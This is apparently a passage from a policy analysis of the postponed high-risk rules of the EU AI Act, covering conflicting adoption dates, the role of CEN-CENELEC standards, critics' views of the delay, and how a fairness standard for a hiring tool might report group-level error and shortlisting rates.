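| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for recruitment software and other uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |

Official sources give different dates for the adoption of the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The regulation, dated 8 July, gives 16 June for Parliament and 29 June for the Council. The European Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), confirms the June vote, so "29 May" is probably a slip for 29 June. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

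Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the two dates for EN 18286. The standard supports Article 17, which covers how the provider organises its work. A provider that follows it fully gains no presumption that its tool is accurate, robust or open to human oversight, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

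The standards on those subjects are still unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft out for comment in May, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a standard on trustworthiness among those in development. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a standard if the public comment stage went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from that stage would then be left for the next version. A standard could therefore give providers legal protection despite a fault that somebody has already pointed out.

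### Whether the delay was necessary

The high-risk rules were originally due to start for the hiring tool on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council justify the new date by saying that standards and guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up authorities. They argue that starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli finds the reason for the Commission's proposal that concerns national authorities stronger than the one that concerns standards. Standards are voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways, but the Act can't work without national authorities to enforce it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* is more critical, arguing that the Commission should have worked on guidance, enforcement and timely standards instead of reopening the law.

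Vera Lúcia Raposo also criticises the delay in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), but because she considers the Act too demanding and says extra time won't fix its design. The same standards are meant to serve hospitals, schools and the police, so a rule that works for one may mean little to another. Notified bodies are scarce, and a provider waiting for a standard today may still not have it in December 2027.

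Caroli's distinction seems right. A provider could run all four tests for the hiring tool this month without any standard, so missing standards justified help and patience more than postponing every duty. Missing authorities were a better reason for delay, because a duty that nobody enforces favours companies that ignore it. Raposo is right that the delay solves nothing by itself, though some of the work is now under way. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. If standards don't appear, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications".

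The delay harms people outside the industry. In the 16 months between the old date and the new one, the hiring tool will wrongly reject about 1,040 qualified applicants at a single employer. During that time, the Act would have required the provider to look for such errors and the employer to supervise the tool, though this would not have prevented every wrongful rejection.

A provider that lawfully puts the first copy of a high-risk system on the market before the rules start can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The provider of the hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid large improvements. An employer can still require compliance in the contract, whatever the launch date.

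### Standards bodies and questions of rights

A standard for fairness in hiring would have to specify what to measure, and might set a limit on the gap between groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the public to know who the experts work for and to have access to the committee's minutes. The group had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, but officials replied that they held no documents containing them.

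The European Commission told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". It accepts that it must monitor the process closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee, where they explain the law but do not vote or draft. The Commission reviews each finished standard and can refuse to publish its reference, and Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law.

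Legislators have good reasons to leave much of this work to standards bodies. They don't know how many files a robustness test needs, and a detailed statute would soon be out of date. Standards are also voluntary, but few small firms will give up the legal protection that comes with following them, so the standards will affect far more people than had a say in them.

Choosing how to measure fairness favours some people over others. The hiring tool, for example, passes a test of equal error rates but fails one of equal shortlisting rates. If engineers chose the measure, they would therefore be deciding whom to favour, even if legislators or courts decided how much unfairness to allow.

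A standard can avoid making that choice by requiring the provider to report shortlisting rates, error rates and precision for every group, with the size of each sample. It can also require the provider to state who set the threshold and why. This would give courts and equality bodies the figures they need to decide whether a gap is lawful, and would leave that decision to them rather than to CEN and CENELEC.
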